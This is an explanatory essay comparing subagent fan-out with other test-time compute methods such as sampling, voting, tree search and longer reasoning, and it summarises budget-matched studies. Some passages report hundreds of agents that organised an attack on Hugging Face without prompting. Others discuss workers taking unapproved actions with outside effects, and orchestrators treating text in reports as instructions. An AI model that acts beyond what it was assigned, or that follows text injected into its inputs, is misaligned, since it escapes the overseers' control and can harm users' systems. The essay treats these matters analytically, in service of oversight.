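# Spawning subagents: more inference-time compute or more agency?

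## Subagents, and the other ways to give a fixed model more computation

A subagent is a separate run of a language model that another run, the orchestrator, starts to do part of a task. The orchestrator may start one subagent or several hundred, and running several at the same time is called fan-out. Each subagent has its own context, which is the text a model reads before it writes the next word, and returns a result for the orchestrator to combine with the others.

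All of this takes computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token requires another pass through the network. Researchers call the computation used to run a trained model inference-time compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Well before subagents became common, they could use more of it on a hard problem by generating many answers and keeping the best, taking a vote among the answers, searching through partial answers, or letting the model reason at greater length. These methods increase the computation used per problem without changing the model. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether fan-out is another such method or something different that uses a similar amount of computation.

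### What happens when a model starts a subagent

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a model starts a subagent. The main run has a tool named Agent, alongside its tools for reading files or running commands. A tool is a function that the surrounding software executes when the model writes a request in the right format. To start a subagent, the model writes a request that names a type of subagent and includes a text prompt that describes the subtask. A general-purpose type exists by default, and the developer can define others beforehand, such as a code reviewer that can read files but not change them. Claude can make the request without being told to when the task fits the written description of an available type, and a user can also ask for a subagent by name.

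The software then opens a new conversation containing the subagent's standing instructions, the prompt, the definitions of the tools it may use and, usually, the project's instruction file. It doesn't include the parent's conversation or anything the parent's tools returned. The parent passes on only the prompt, so if the prompt leaves out a file path or an error message, the subagent starts without that information. One variant, the fork, instead begins with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

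From here the subagent proceeds like any other run. It reads, searches, executes commands and reasons in its own context, perhaps over many turns, and sends back only its final message. The orchestrator can therefore get a short summary of dozens of files without reading them itself, which is a large part of the appeal because a model can only take in so much text at once. Running subagents in parallel also saves time, since they finish when the slowest one does, while a single run would need the sum of all their times. By default, Anthropic's subagents work in the background and their reports arrive in a later turn. The orchestrator waits only when its next step depends on a report.

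In the last step, the orchestrator merges the subagents' reports. Each report enters its context as text that it can quote, shorten or disregard, and no rule dictates how it must weigh one report against another. Claude Code, the program that runs these calls, scans each report before the orchestrator reads it and neutralizes text that imitates the program's own control tags. This precaution makes sense because the orchestrator could treat text in a report as instructions.

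Merging results also seems to be where current models do worst. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. The orchestrator was barred from using tools or answering by itself, so that the result depended on how it handled its subagents. A language model then graded how well it split the task, delegated the pieces and merged the results. Merging received consistently lower grades than the other two. The paper defines starting a subagent as choosing four things, (*r*, *m*, *τ*, *c*): a role description, the underlying model, a set of tools, and a local context that holds the subtask.

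### Many attempts at the same question

In best-of-n, the model attempts the whole problem n times, and a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, scores the attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 32, this is about 81%. Another 32 attempts would help much less, raising it only to 96%.

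The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, but real problems vary in difficulty. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. This was a striking result for a weak and cheap model, since the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But if every bug had carried the same 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Some bugs were well within the model's reach and others were close to hopeless. Where p is zero, more attempts don't help. The Pythia models, an older family in the same study, solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

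Bug fixes come with tests that can identify a good attempt. Without a reliable verifier, a model can generate the right answer without it ever being selected. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best method they tried for selecting one answer rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

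Later work has mostly confirmed that selection is the hard part. In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) had models judge their own samples on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set that experts wrote to be difficult. Accuracy rose from 62.0% with one sample to 74.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but fell from 42.7% to 37.3% for Gemma 4 31B, at about fifteen times the cost. With only 50 questions, Gemma's five-point drop may be noise, but the result shows no gain close to what coverage would allow.

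The curve flattens even with a good verifier. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours each on twelve long tasks with automatic scoring, from speeding up graphics-chip code to writing formal proofs. They illustrate the flattening for graded scores with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run drawn at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two averages 7.1, and the best of all five is 9. The second draw adds 1.7 points, and the next three together add 1.9. In their experiments, 50 independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 agents did.

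Majority voting replaces the verifier with a count. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model solve a problem many times, threw the reasoning away and returned the most common final answer. Take a question with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of five votes are right is

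0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68,

and with 41 votes it is about 90%. At 40% accuracy the same arithmetic works in reverse, and five votes are right only 32% of the time. With many possible answers the threshold is kinder, because mistakes scatter while correct solutions agree, and a correct answer can then win with well under half the votes. A mistake that the model makes every time wins too. On grade-school word problems, 40 samples per question lifted the PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can compare, a number or a letter, and so it does not carry over directly to a computer program or an essay.

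Both methods look like fan-out because they run one model many times at once. Unlike in fan-out, each run gets the entire question. No run has access to another's output, and the developer decides in advance how many runs there will be and how to choose among them.

### Searching, and reasoning for longer

Tree search scores partial answers and continues from the most promising ones, rather than waiting for complete answers. Suppose a solution takes three steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so at least one of five attempts succeeds about 13% of the time. Those five attempts contain fifteen steps. Tree search can use the same fifteen steps to write five candidates for the first step, keep a good one, write five for the second, and so on. Each stage then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, about 83%, and all three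 succeed about 58% of the time. This example overstates the benefit of tree search because it assumes a scorer that uses no computation and is never wrong.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model itself as the scorer. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. At each of three steps, GPT-4 proposed intermediate equations and rated the chance of reaching 24 with the remaining numbers as sure, maybe or impossible. A fixed program then kept the five best candidates. This method solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 4% for a single chain of reasoning and 49% for the best of 100 chains, picked with knowledge of the right answer. About 60% of the single chains had already gone wrong at the first equation, and early scoring helps most with such early errors.

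However, the search used more computation than it appears to. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 visited positions per puzzle and four model calls at each, or about 280 calls in all. These calls differ in length from a full chain, so comparing 280 calls with 100 chains is also inexact, but the search certainly used extra computation to get its higher score.

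*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with best-of-n at equal compute budgets, using a trained scorer that judged individual steps. Search did better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind best-of-n. The likely reason is that a stronger search is better at finding solutions that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Some of the selected solutions ended with repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

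Like fan-out, tree search runs branches in parallel, and it uses the results of one round to choose what happens in the next. But the branches are competing beginnings of the same answer. A program adds and prunes them by rules the developer wrote, so the model doesn't decide how many branches to use at each point.

The serial option is to reason for longer. A model writes a chain of thought, its intermediate reasoning, before its answer, and each new line can draw on all the earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rough rule that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. If accuracy rose from 50% to 55% when the reasoning grew from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, the rule would predict 60% at 4,000 and 65% at 8,000. The first five points took 1,000 more tokens, and the last five would take 4,000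 more. The guide also warns of overthinking, where a model keeps generating after it has reached the obvious answer and sometimes abandons it.

Snell and colleagues saw a version of that problem in models they had trained to revise their own answers. When a model revised a correct answer, it made the answer wrong about 38% of the time. They got around this by choosing among all the answers in the chain of revisions instead of taking the last. With that fix, revising in sequence narrowly beat drawing the same number of answers in parallel. Easy questions did best with revision alone and hard ones with a mix of revision and parallel sampling, but no search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions. By choosing the mix according to difficulty, they matched or beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for instance 64 samples where best-of-n needed 256.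 That comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per question they used to estimate difficulty.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason at length, and its successors do so without any outside procedure. Longer reasoning is still not a complete substitute for more runs. In 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, doubling an agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score on a network node classification task from 52.0 to 52.7. The best of two independent six-hour agents scored higher for the same number of agent-hours. Wang and colleagues varied session length only on this task, so this is a single data point.

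### Where fan-out sits among them

The methods differ in whether the work runs in parallel or in sequence, whether each run gets the whole question or only part, and who decides on the procedure. The next section groups them according to which runs read one another's output, a distinction that matters more once budgets are equal.

| Method | Order of the work | What each run works on | Who sets the procedure |
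|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Parallel | The whole question | The developer, in advance |
| Majority voting | Parallel | The whole question | The developer, in advance |
| Tree search | Parallel within a step, serial between steps | Rival partial answers to one question | The developer, in advance |
| Longer chain of thought | Serial | The whole question, in one context | The model, as it writes |
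| Fan-out | Mostly parallel, sometimes in rounds | Usually different parts of the task | The orchestrator, during the task |

When a task is split into parts, every part must succeed, whereas best-of-n needs only one successful attempt. If a task has eight parts and each subagent gets its part right 95% of the time, the whole comes out right only 66% of the time. Reliably checking each part and retrying once if the check fails would raise that to 98%. Splitting a task helps when the parts are much easier than the whole, or when the whole does not fit into one context, but it depends on the orchestrator noticing a bad part. This may be why merging matters so much in the results of Gao and colleagues.

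The distinction in the last column of the table is less firm than it looks. Meng and Zhang built a system that chooses its own procedure but never divides the problem. Its orchestrator has workers make new attempts in directions it names, has a worker compare earlier attempts and write a better one, and finally proposes an answer, which another worker tries to refute. The orchestrator does not attempt the question itself, and the workers have no memory and no separate parts of the problem. Meng and Zhang present the system as test-time scaling, and their comparison holds cost per problem roughly equal. On two sets of questions with three models each, the system came first or tied for first in five of the six comparisons. Its closest rival was a fixed procedure that samples several answers and then uses one more call to write a new answer from them. With Gemma on Humanity's Last Exam, the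 two tied at 60.7%, while majority voting reached 44.7%. Most of the advantage over voting therefore came from letting a run read the other answers, and the orchestrator's freedom to choose added little.

*SwarmResearch* (2026) has a more favourable result for procedures the model chooses, on open-ended optimization problems. It compares the best fixed schedule, which sets the number of parallel agents and rounds in advance, with an orchestrator that varies both as it goes. The orchestrator won on four of five tasks and added only 7.7% to the output tokens, because the 60 subagents did nearly all the writing. But an orchestrator can also make results worse. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of nine others that could not communicate with each other, the team scored below the same number of independent agents on all three tasks they report, at every budget. The workers waited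 for the manager and could share what they found only through it. So a structure the model chooses sometimes helps, on tasks where it can shift effort toward what is working, and sometimes creates a bottleneck.

### More tokens, or more of an agent?

On one view, spawning subagents is another way to use more tokens. The newsletter Understanding AI describes swarms (large groups of cooperating agents) as a second way to turn computing power into better results, alongside the long reasoning that o1 introduced. Much of the technical literature takes this view without arguing for it. *ATLAS* (2026) includes orchestration in its survey of test-time scaling, along with repeated sampling and rules for when to stop sampling. *AIRA_2* (2026) models a research system's performance as a function of the number of subagents and wall-clock hours, and uses the formula to compare running more subagents for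 less time with running fewer for longer on a given budget. The formula does not include what the subagents are permitted to do.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University whose work the newsletter describes, models swarms the way economists model teams of people. A parameter λ measures how well a task divides. In the usual form of the model, N workers finish the task N^λ times as fast as one. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the range for human teams. A hundred agents would then be 10 to 25 times as fast as one, and 4 to 10 times as expensive for the same piece of work. On these numbers, a swarm is an inefficient way to save time, and existing concepts are enough to describe it.

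The other view holds that delegation makes the system more of an agent. Agency here means the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing actions that change its surroundings; a later section covers the formal definitions. A model that starts subagents sets goals for other runs, decides what information they get, and may give them access to commands and accounts, whereas a longer chain of thought changes nothing outside the model's own context until it answers. People cite the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which, as Understanding AI recounts, hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided the work without being prompted to. This behavior had some basis in training, since OpenAI had trained its models in environments with other agents and tools for messaging them, but it is hard to describe as just drawing extra samples from a model.

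One system can fit both views, but they lead to different expectations. If fan-out is only a way to spend tokens, best-of-n or longer reasoning should score nearly as well on a matched budget (the same tokens, dollars or hours). Any gain that remains needs another explanation, which may be only that the runs shared useful information. Greater agency would have to show up in what the system does, which benchmark scores measure poorly. An orchestrator could score below majority voting on every question set and still take actions that no one asked for.

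Four features are candidates for what makes delegation more agentic, where it does:

- Persistent subgoals: an intermediate aim can outlast the call or context in which a run set it, so that other runs go on working toward it.
- Tool access: a worker may be able to change files, use accounts or reach a network, and not only to return text.
- Independent action: a worker may take a step with outside effects that no person or orchestrator assigned or approved.
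- Self-chosen structure: the model decides at run time how many workers to start, what each one does and who reports to whom.

None of these is unique to fan-out. In the repeated-sampling experiment on SWE-bench Lite, each of the 250 attempts was a multi-turn run with tools for navigating and editing a code base. Each sample was therefore a small agent, but none delegated anything. Conversely, Meng and Zhang's workers are subagents by any definition, yet they only answer a question. Counting runs does not distinguish the two cases.

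The distinction matters in practice because a compute budget, the obvious control, limits the amount of computation well enough but may not limit agency. In Claude Code, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so a cap on usage covers the whole group however the orchestrator divides that usage. A cap also limits how many samples a developer can draw or how long a model can reason. If fan-out were only another way to add computation, a cap would be most of what an overseer needed.

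A command that deletes a directory or sends a password to a stranger takes perhaps a few dozen tokens. A large computation budget is harmless if a run can only return text, but a small one gives little protection if the run has access to a production server. Anthropic's subagent settings list the turn limit and reasoning effort separately from the tools a subagent may use and its permissions for using them, so a developer can set the first two to their minimum and leave tools and permissions unrestricted. Gao and colleagues also separate the execution budget, which covers steps, number of agents, delay and money, from the set of tools and outside environments.

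## Question answering with budgets held equal

Closed question answering removes most of what a team of subagents could add beyond using more tokens. The subagents have no tools and can change nothing outside their own contexts, and the task ends in a short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. If a team still has an advantage on the same budget, it must come from dividing the work or from letting runs read one another's output. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested four models and five kinds of team and mostly found no such advantage.

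### One run against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela took questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Each question requires a chain of several facts. For example, to name the country where the wife of a museum's architect was born, a model must identify the architect, the wife, her birthplace and then the country. They used only the MuSiQue questions with four such steps. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both datasets, for eight pairings in total. The prompts contained the question and no documents, so the models answered from memory.

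The budget covers thinking tokens, which a run writes as intermediate reasoning, but not prompts or final answers. This favors the teams, whose members all have to read the question and often each other's work.

The single agent received the whole budget in one call. The teams had to share it:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, and each worker passes its output to the next.
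- Subtask-parallel: a planner hands out separate subtasks that workers solve at the same time. This is the closest of the five to fan-out.
- Parallel roles: four workers get the full question. Two try to solve it, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- Debate: two workers answer, and each then criticizes the other's answer.
- Ensemble: several workers answer independently.

In every design, a last call reads the workers' outputs and gives the final answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight pairings.

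| Design | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent. At every budget from 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, although debate, parallel roles and the ensemble were within a point of it by 10,000 tokens. Subtask-parallel, which splits the question, trailed by almost five points at 1,000 tokens and by about three at 10,000. Stronger models did not change the order. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 49.1% of the MuSiQue questions alone and 48.9% as a sequential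 team.

The single agent and the sequential team often fail on different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 1,175 MuSiQue questions under both arrangements, with 1,000 tokens each. Both got the same 265 right, the single agent alone got another 124, and the team alone got another 72. The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the right one but sometimes led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but didn't give it as its final answer. Gao and colleagues saw the same weakness in their orchestrators, which did worst at merging.

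### Equal on paper

All these budgets are ceilings, and a run can stop well below its ceiling. With 10,000 tokens allowed on FRAMES, Qwen used an average of 1,307 as a single agent (scoring 26.3%), 4,061 as a debate team (24.0%) and 5,571 as an ensemble (26.3%). At the high budgets, the teams did three or four times as much reasoning for no gain. This strengthens the case against them, but it also leaves unknown how the single agent would have scored if it had actually used 4,000 tokens.

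Budgets are harder to hold equal with Gemini. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide, which the models can overshoot or undershoot. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens from Flash on MuSiQue, Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for the single agent, but the visible reasoning came to only 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens. The visible reasoning was practically the same length at a tenth of the budget. The reported count may include reasoning that Google doesn't show. An outsider can equalize only the tokens requested, and has no reliable count of the tokens used.

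The distortion is worst at 100 tokens, the one budget where the teams look good. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 36.8% as a single agent to 64.9% as a debate team, but the interface counted 84 thinking tokens for the single agent and 317 for the team. Flash stayed under 100 by the interface's count, but its debate team's visible reasoning was about four times as long as its single agent's. Qwen and DeepSeek, which did stop at 100, gained only about 2 points from debate on average, compared with 14 for the two Gemini models. So most of the teams' advantage at 100 tokens probably comes from extra reasoning that the budget didn't prevent. Tran and Kiela also discount this budget because 100 tokens are too few for any of the systems to reason usefully.

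Gemini's tendency to stop early also explains the best result for a team at a large budget. With 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Pro scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone. Tran and Kiela then prompted the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh several interpretations before answering. It reasoned for longer and scored 45.5%, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for debate. The same instruction mostly lowered the scores of the open models, which had not been stopping early.

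### Why one run should win, and when it should not

Tran and Kiela have a theoretical reason to expect their result. Write Y for the correct answer, C for everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M for the messages that pass between the members of a team. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. If the team computes M from C, perhaps with some randomness, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

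I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Processing can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. Therefore P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M), where P_e is the lowest error rate an ideal reader could reach. Anyone who holds C can generate M from it and apply any rule that works on M, just as a person with a full report can write the summary and answer from that.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a reader with unlimited computing power. The number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, so a message containing "83 and 97" adds no information in this technical sense, though it saves the recipient the work of factoring. The same reasoning would make a chain of thought worthless, because a model computes it from the question and from random choices that have nothing to do with the answer. But chains of thought raise accuracy, so a model with limited computing power can benefit from text that carries no new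 information.

The inequality also does not distinguish between the systems in the experiment. In all five team designs, the call that gives the final answer receives the original question along with the workers' outputs, so it has all the information the single agent started with. An ideal reader would do equally well in either position. The differences in the table must therefore come from how well a real model uses its tokens, and only an experiment can measure that.

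The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, but models often don't, especially when the context is long or noisy. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the reasoning Qwen wrote before answering. When they replaced 30% of that text with random tokens, the single agent still led the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the team led, 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words gave the team a smaller lead, but deleting words or inserting up to 30 irrelevant sentences left the single agent ahead. The team likely took the lead because each of its steps ends with a short written output, which the next step received undamaged. The experiment supports the idea that a damaged context can favor a team, but ordinary tasks don't replace most of a model's reasoning with random tokens, so it doesn't show how long or messy a real context must be before a team does better.

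The other condition is that the messages contain nothing the single agent lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a framework for comparing teams with single agents, puts this in terms of evidence. Let X_shared be what every worker sees and X₁ to X_K what each of K workers sees privately. Communication can add information about the answer only if

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0,

that is, if the private evidence taken together bears on the answer beyond what everyone already knows. When all the workers get the same prompt, the left side is zero.

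He then built a task that meets the condition. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. Every copy saw the same four clues, which favored a wrong candidate, and two of six private clues, which favored the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote of 30 separate answers scored 1.0% on about the same number of tokens. But guessing would score 25%, and a single run that saw all the clues scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, compared with more than 23,000 for the debate. The copies mentioned all their private clues on only 6% of the questions. Replacing their messages with ones from unrelated questions raised the score to 24.8%, so the debate's lead over voting is not good evidence that the copies learned anything from one another. Splitting the evidence makes a gain from communication possible, but this small model could not make use of it.

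This is relevant to ordinary subagents, which usually start without the parent's conversation. If the orchestrator already has all the evidence in a form it can use, dividing it among workers leaves each with only part of it, and they must then communicate to make up for what they lack.

### Which runs read one another

Systems labeled "multi-agent" work in very different ways, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts them by how information flows. He calls a sequence of model calls a thread if each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. Runs are independent if no call reads another thread's output and a fixed rule, such as a vote count, turns their outputs into an answer. They are communicating runs if any call reads another thread's output.

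Best-of-n with a test suite, majority voting and a long chain of thought all count as independent. Fan-out counts as communicating even when the workers don't message each other, because the orchestrator reads their reports. Tran and Kiela's ensemble also counts as communicating, because a model chooses among the answers instead of a vote. But their sequential team is a single thread spread over several calls, and PACE classifies it as longer thinking. The remaining evidence against communication in their study comes from the other four designs. Debate, the strongest of these, scores lower on average than the single agent at every budget above 100 tokens.

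Tree search is harder to classify. In Yao and colleagues' program for the Game of 24, each call that proposes an equation reads the puzzle and one partial solution, and each call that rates a position reads only that position. Branches share their early steps, so the definition works only if two threads may have a common beginning. If they may, tree search belongs with the independent runs, because no call reads a rival branch. The branches do affect each other, since the program compares their ratings and drops the weak ones, but it does this by a fixed rule and not through text that a model reads. A version in which the model compared several partial answers and picked one would count as communicating.

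The classification is meant to settle what a team has to beat, and is not evidence about agency. If tree search counts as independent, a team that beats majority voting has not yet shown that its communication helped, because a good search might have done better on the same budget.

### Splitting a gain in two

A fair comparison also needs an agreed measure of resource use. PACE records six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or verifiers. No experiment can hold all six equal, since a parallel team with the same tokens as a single run will usually finish sooner. Researchers should therefore choose which resources to match before they see any results.

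Budgets often don't need to be exactly equal, because the requirement depends on the claim. Crediting a team with a gain requires a baseline that had at least as much of the chosen resources as the team. Ruling out a gain requires only a baseline that had no more than the team and scored at least as well. If a team beats a baseline that had less, the result supports neither conclusion.

Let p_A be the team's accuracy, p_G the accuracy of a single run, and f(B) the best accuracy that any arrangement of independent runs could reach on the team's budget B. The team's lead over the single run then splits into two parts:

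p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G].

The last bracket is the compute effect, the gain that independent runs could have achieved with the same resources. The bracket before it is the coordination effect. Nobody can measure f(B) directly, because that would mean trying every possible arrangement. But any baseline within the budget gives a lower bound on f(B), and therefore an upper bound on the coordination effect.

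Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this to *Debate or Vote*, a 2025 paper by Choi, Zhu and Li. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single run scored 0.670, a debate among five agents scored 0.715, and a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, given before they read one another's, scored 0.747. The debate's 4.5-point gain over a single run therefore splits into a compute effect of at least 7.6 points and a coordination effect of at most −3.1 (he takes the differences before rounding). The debate includes the five first answers and adds another round, so the vote must have used fewer resources, and the rule for excluding a gain applies. The true coordination effect could be even lower if another independent method would have beaten 0.747.

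If the debate had won, a vote of five would have been too weak a comparison. To find how many samples use as many tokens as a debate, PACE gives the formula

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

Here K is the number of debaters, T the number of rounds, and r the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes, with the prompt making up the rest. Each debater makes one call per round, which accounts for KT samples. In every round after the opening one, each of the K debaters also reads K − 1 messages, and each message costs a fraction r of a sample. With five debaters, two rounds and r = 0.5,

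k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20.

A debate of this kind should be compared with a vote over 20 answers. With ten debaters, the vote needs 65 answers, because the number of messages read grows roughly with the square of the number of debaters. The formula assumes that debaters read only the previous round. If they reread the whole history, the cost also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

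Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a comparison himself, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A single run scored 40.8%. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982. Voting therefore matched debate's 16-point gain without any communication and with fewer tokens. The estimated effect of coordination is −1.5 points, with an interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so a small benefit remains possible. The debaters unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Voting relies on variety in mistakes, and agents lose some of that variety when they adopt each other's answers.

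He also applied the rule to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. For 356 of them, the same study contains a baseline that scored at least as well with no more of the known resources. Another 51 came out ahead under an equal limit or with lower observed resource use, and 109 remain undecided because the baselines used less or the studies didn't report enough. Of the 123 configurations that had beaten a single run and were also compared with repeated sampling, 53 lost their lead once the baseline got more than one attempt. These counts don't measure how often coordination helps in general, because he did not choose the nine studies at random and six of them set out to check claims made for teams.

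There are exceptions even without tools. In Meng and Zhang's test of Gemma, the fixed procedure that clearly beat majority voting counts as communicating under PACE, because one call reads all the samples before it writes the answer. This is the smallest possible communicating system, with only one extra call and no team in any interesting sense. When the samples rarely agree on a final answer but contain useful pieces, that call can use pieces that a vote would ignore.

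### When the runs can use tools

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on tasks where the agents have to act to get information. Its six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web browsing, planning in Minecraft, office work, bug fixing and command-line tasks. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, a program just joined the agents' outputs together. A centralized team had an orchestrator, a decentralized team let all the agents talk to each other, and a hybrid team did both. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

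The results vary much more than in question answering. On the financial tasks, a single agent averaged 0.349 and a centralized team 0.631, which is 80.8% higher. On the Minecraft tasks, a single agent averaged 0.568, the best team 0.346 and the independent team 0.170. Most teams scored about the same as a single agent on office work and browsing, though independent teams did 35% worse at browsing. The bug-fixing and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

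The Minecraft logs show how using a team can hurt performance. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which was available instantly, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the remaining agent did necessary work. Each step depended on the one before it, so the agents couldn't work in parallel, and their messages used up turns that the single agent spent on the task.

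Most of the financial result doesn't depend on agents reading one another's work, though it looks like the strongest case for coordination so far. Independent teams scored about 0.55, 57% above the single agent, so by the PACE rule coordination can account for at most 8 of the 28 points the centralized team gained. The independent teams were also a weak baseline, because nothing voted on their outputs or chose among them. On browsing, a decentralized team scored 0.347, far above the independent team but only 3 points above a single agent working for longer, so f(B) has to include long single runs as well.

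Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations, or cycles of reasoning and tool use, so each team member got fewer than a single agent. Tokens were not equal. By the paper's measure of overhead, which is based on extra turns, an independent team was 58% above a single agent and a hybrid team 515% above. If a team used more tokens and still did worse, as in Minecraft, the finding against it is safe. Where a team won, part of the gain may have come from tokens that the iteration limit did not count.

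Kim and colleagues conclude from all six benchmarks that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Tran and Kiela's results show no such threshold. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the disagreement to the tasks and to what each study held equal. Kim and colleagues tested long sequences of tool use under an iteration limit, where errors carry over from step to step and coordination takes turns away from capable agents. Tran and Kiela used self-contained questions under a thinking-token limit, where a single run matches or beats debate from 500 tokens upward, regardless of its initial accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also split the published comparisons at 45% single-agent accuracy. In Tran and Kiela's study, debate and sequential teams trailed the single agent by 0.4 points below that threshold and by 1.4 points above it. In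 Kim and colleagues' study, teams led by 5.6 points below the threshold and trailed by 13.9 points above it.

That explanation is plausible for the 45% ceiling, but the 18 comparisons he took from Kim and colleagues cover only bug fixing and command-line work, so they leave out the large gain on financial tasks. Accuracy and type of task are also hard to separate with six benchmarks, since the Minecraft tasks, where teams did worst, are both sequential and relatively easy for a single agent.

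A better explanation for the financial gain is probably that an analyst's question breaks into parts that need different figures, and each worker can use tools to fetch its own. The workers' messages are then no longer derived only from context the single agent already has, so the data processing argument doesn't apply. A single agent with the same tools could eventually fetch the same figures, so a team's advantage would depend on how much one run can collect and still use before it reaches the limit.

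## Anthropic's research system: subagents that search the web

Web research reaches that limit quickly, because the pages relevant to a question can contain far more text than fits in one context. Anthropic's Research feature lets Claude search the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected services, and it divides large questions among subagents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a post by the engineers who built the feature, describes the design and reports the benefits and drawbacks of using extra agents.

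### From a question to a cited report

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first plans its approach. It saves the plan to external memory because the software truncates a context that grows past 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one part of the question. Each subagent searches, reads the results, reasons about what is still missing and searches again before it reports to the lead. The lead combines the reports and decides whether to start more subagents or change its strategy. Once the lead has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the draft and the source documents to find the passages to cite.

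The lead agent chooses how many subagents to start, within guidelines in its prompt. Anthropic added the guidelines because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The guidelines are one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

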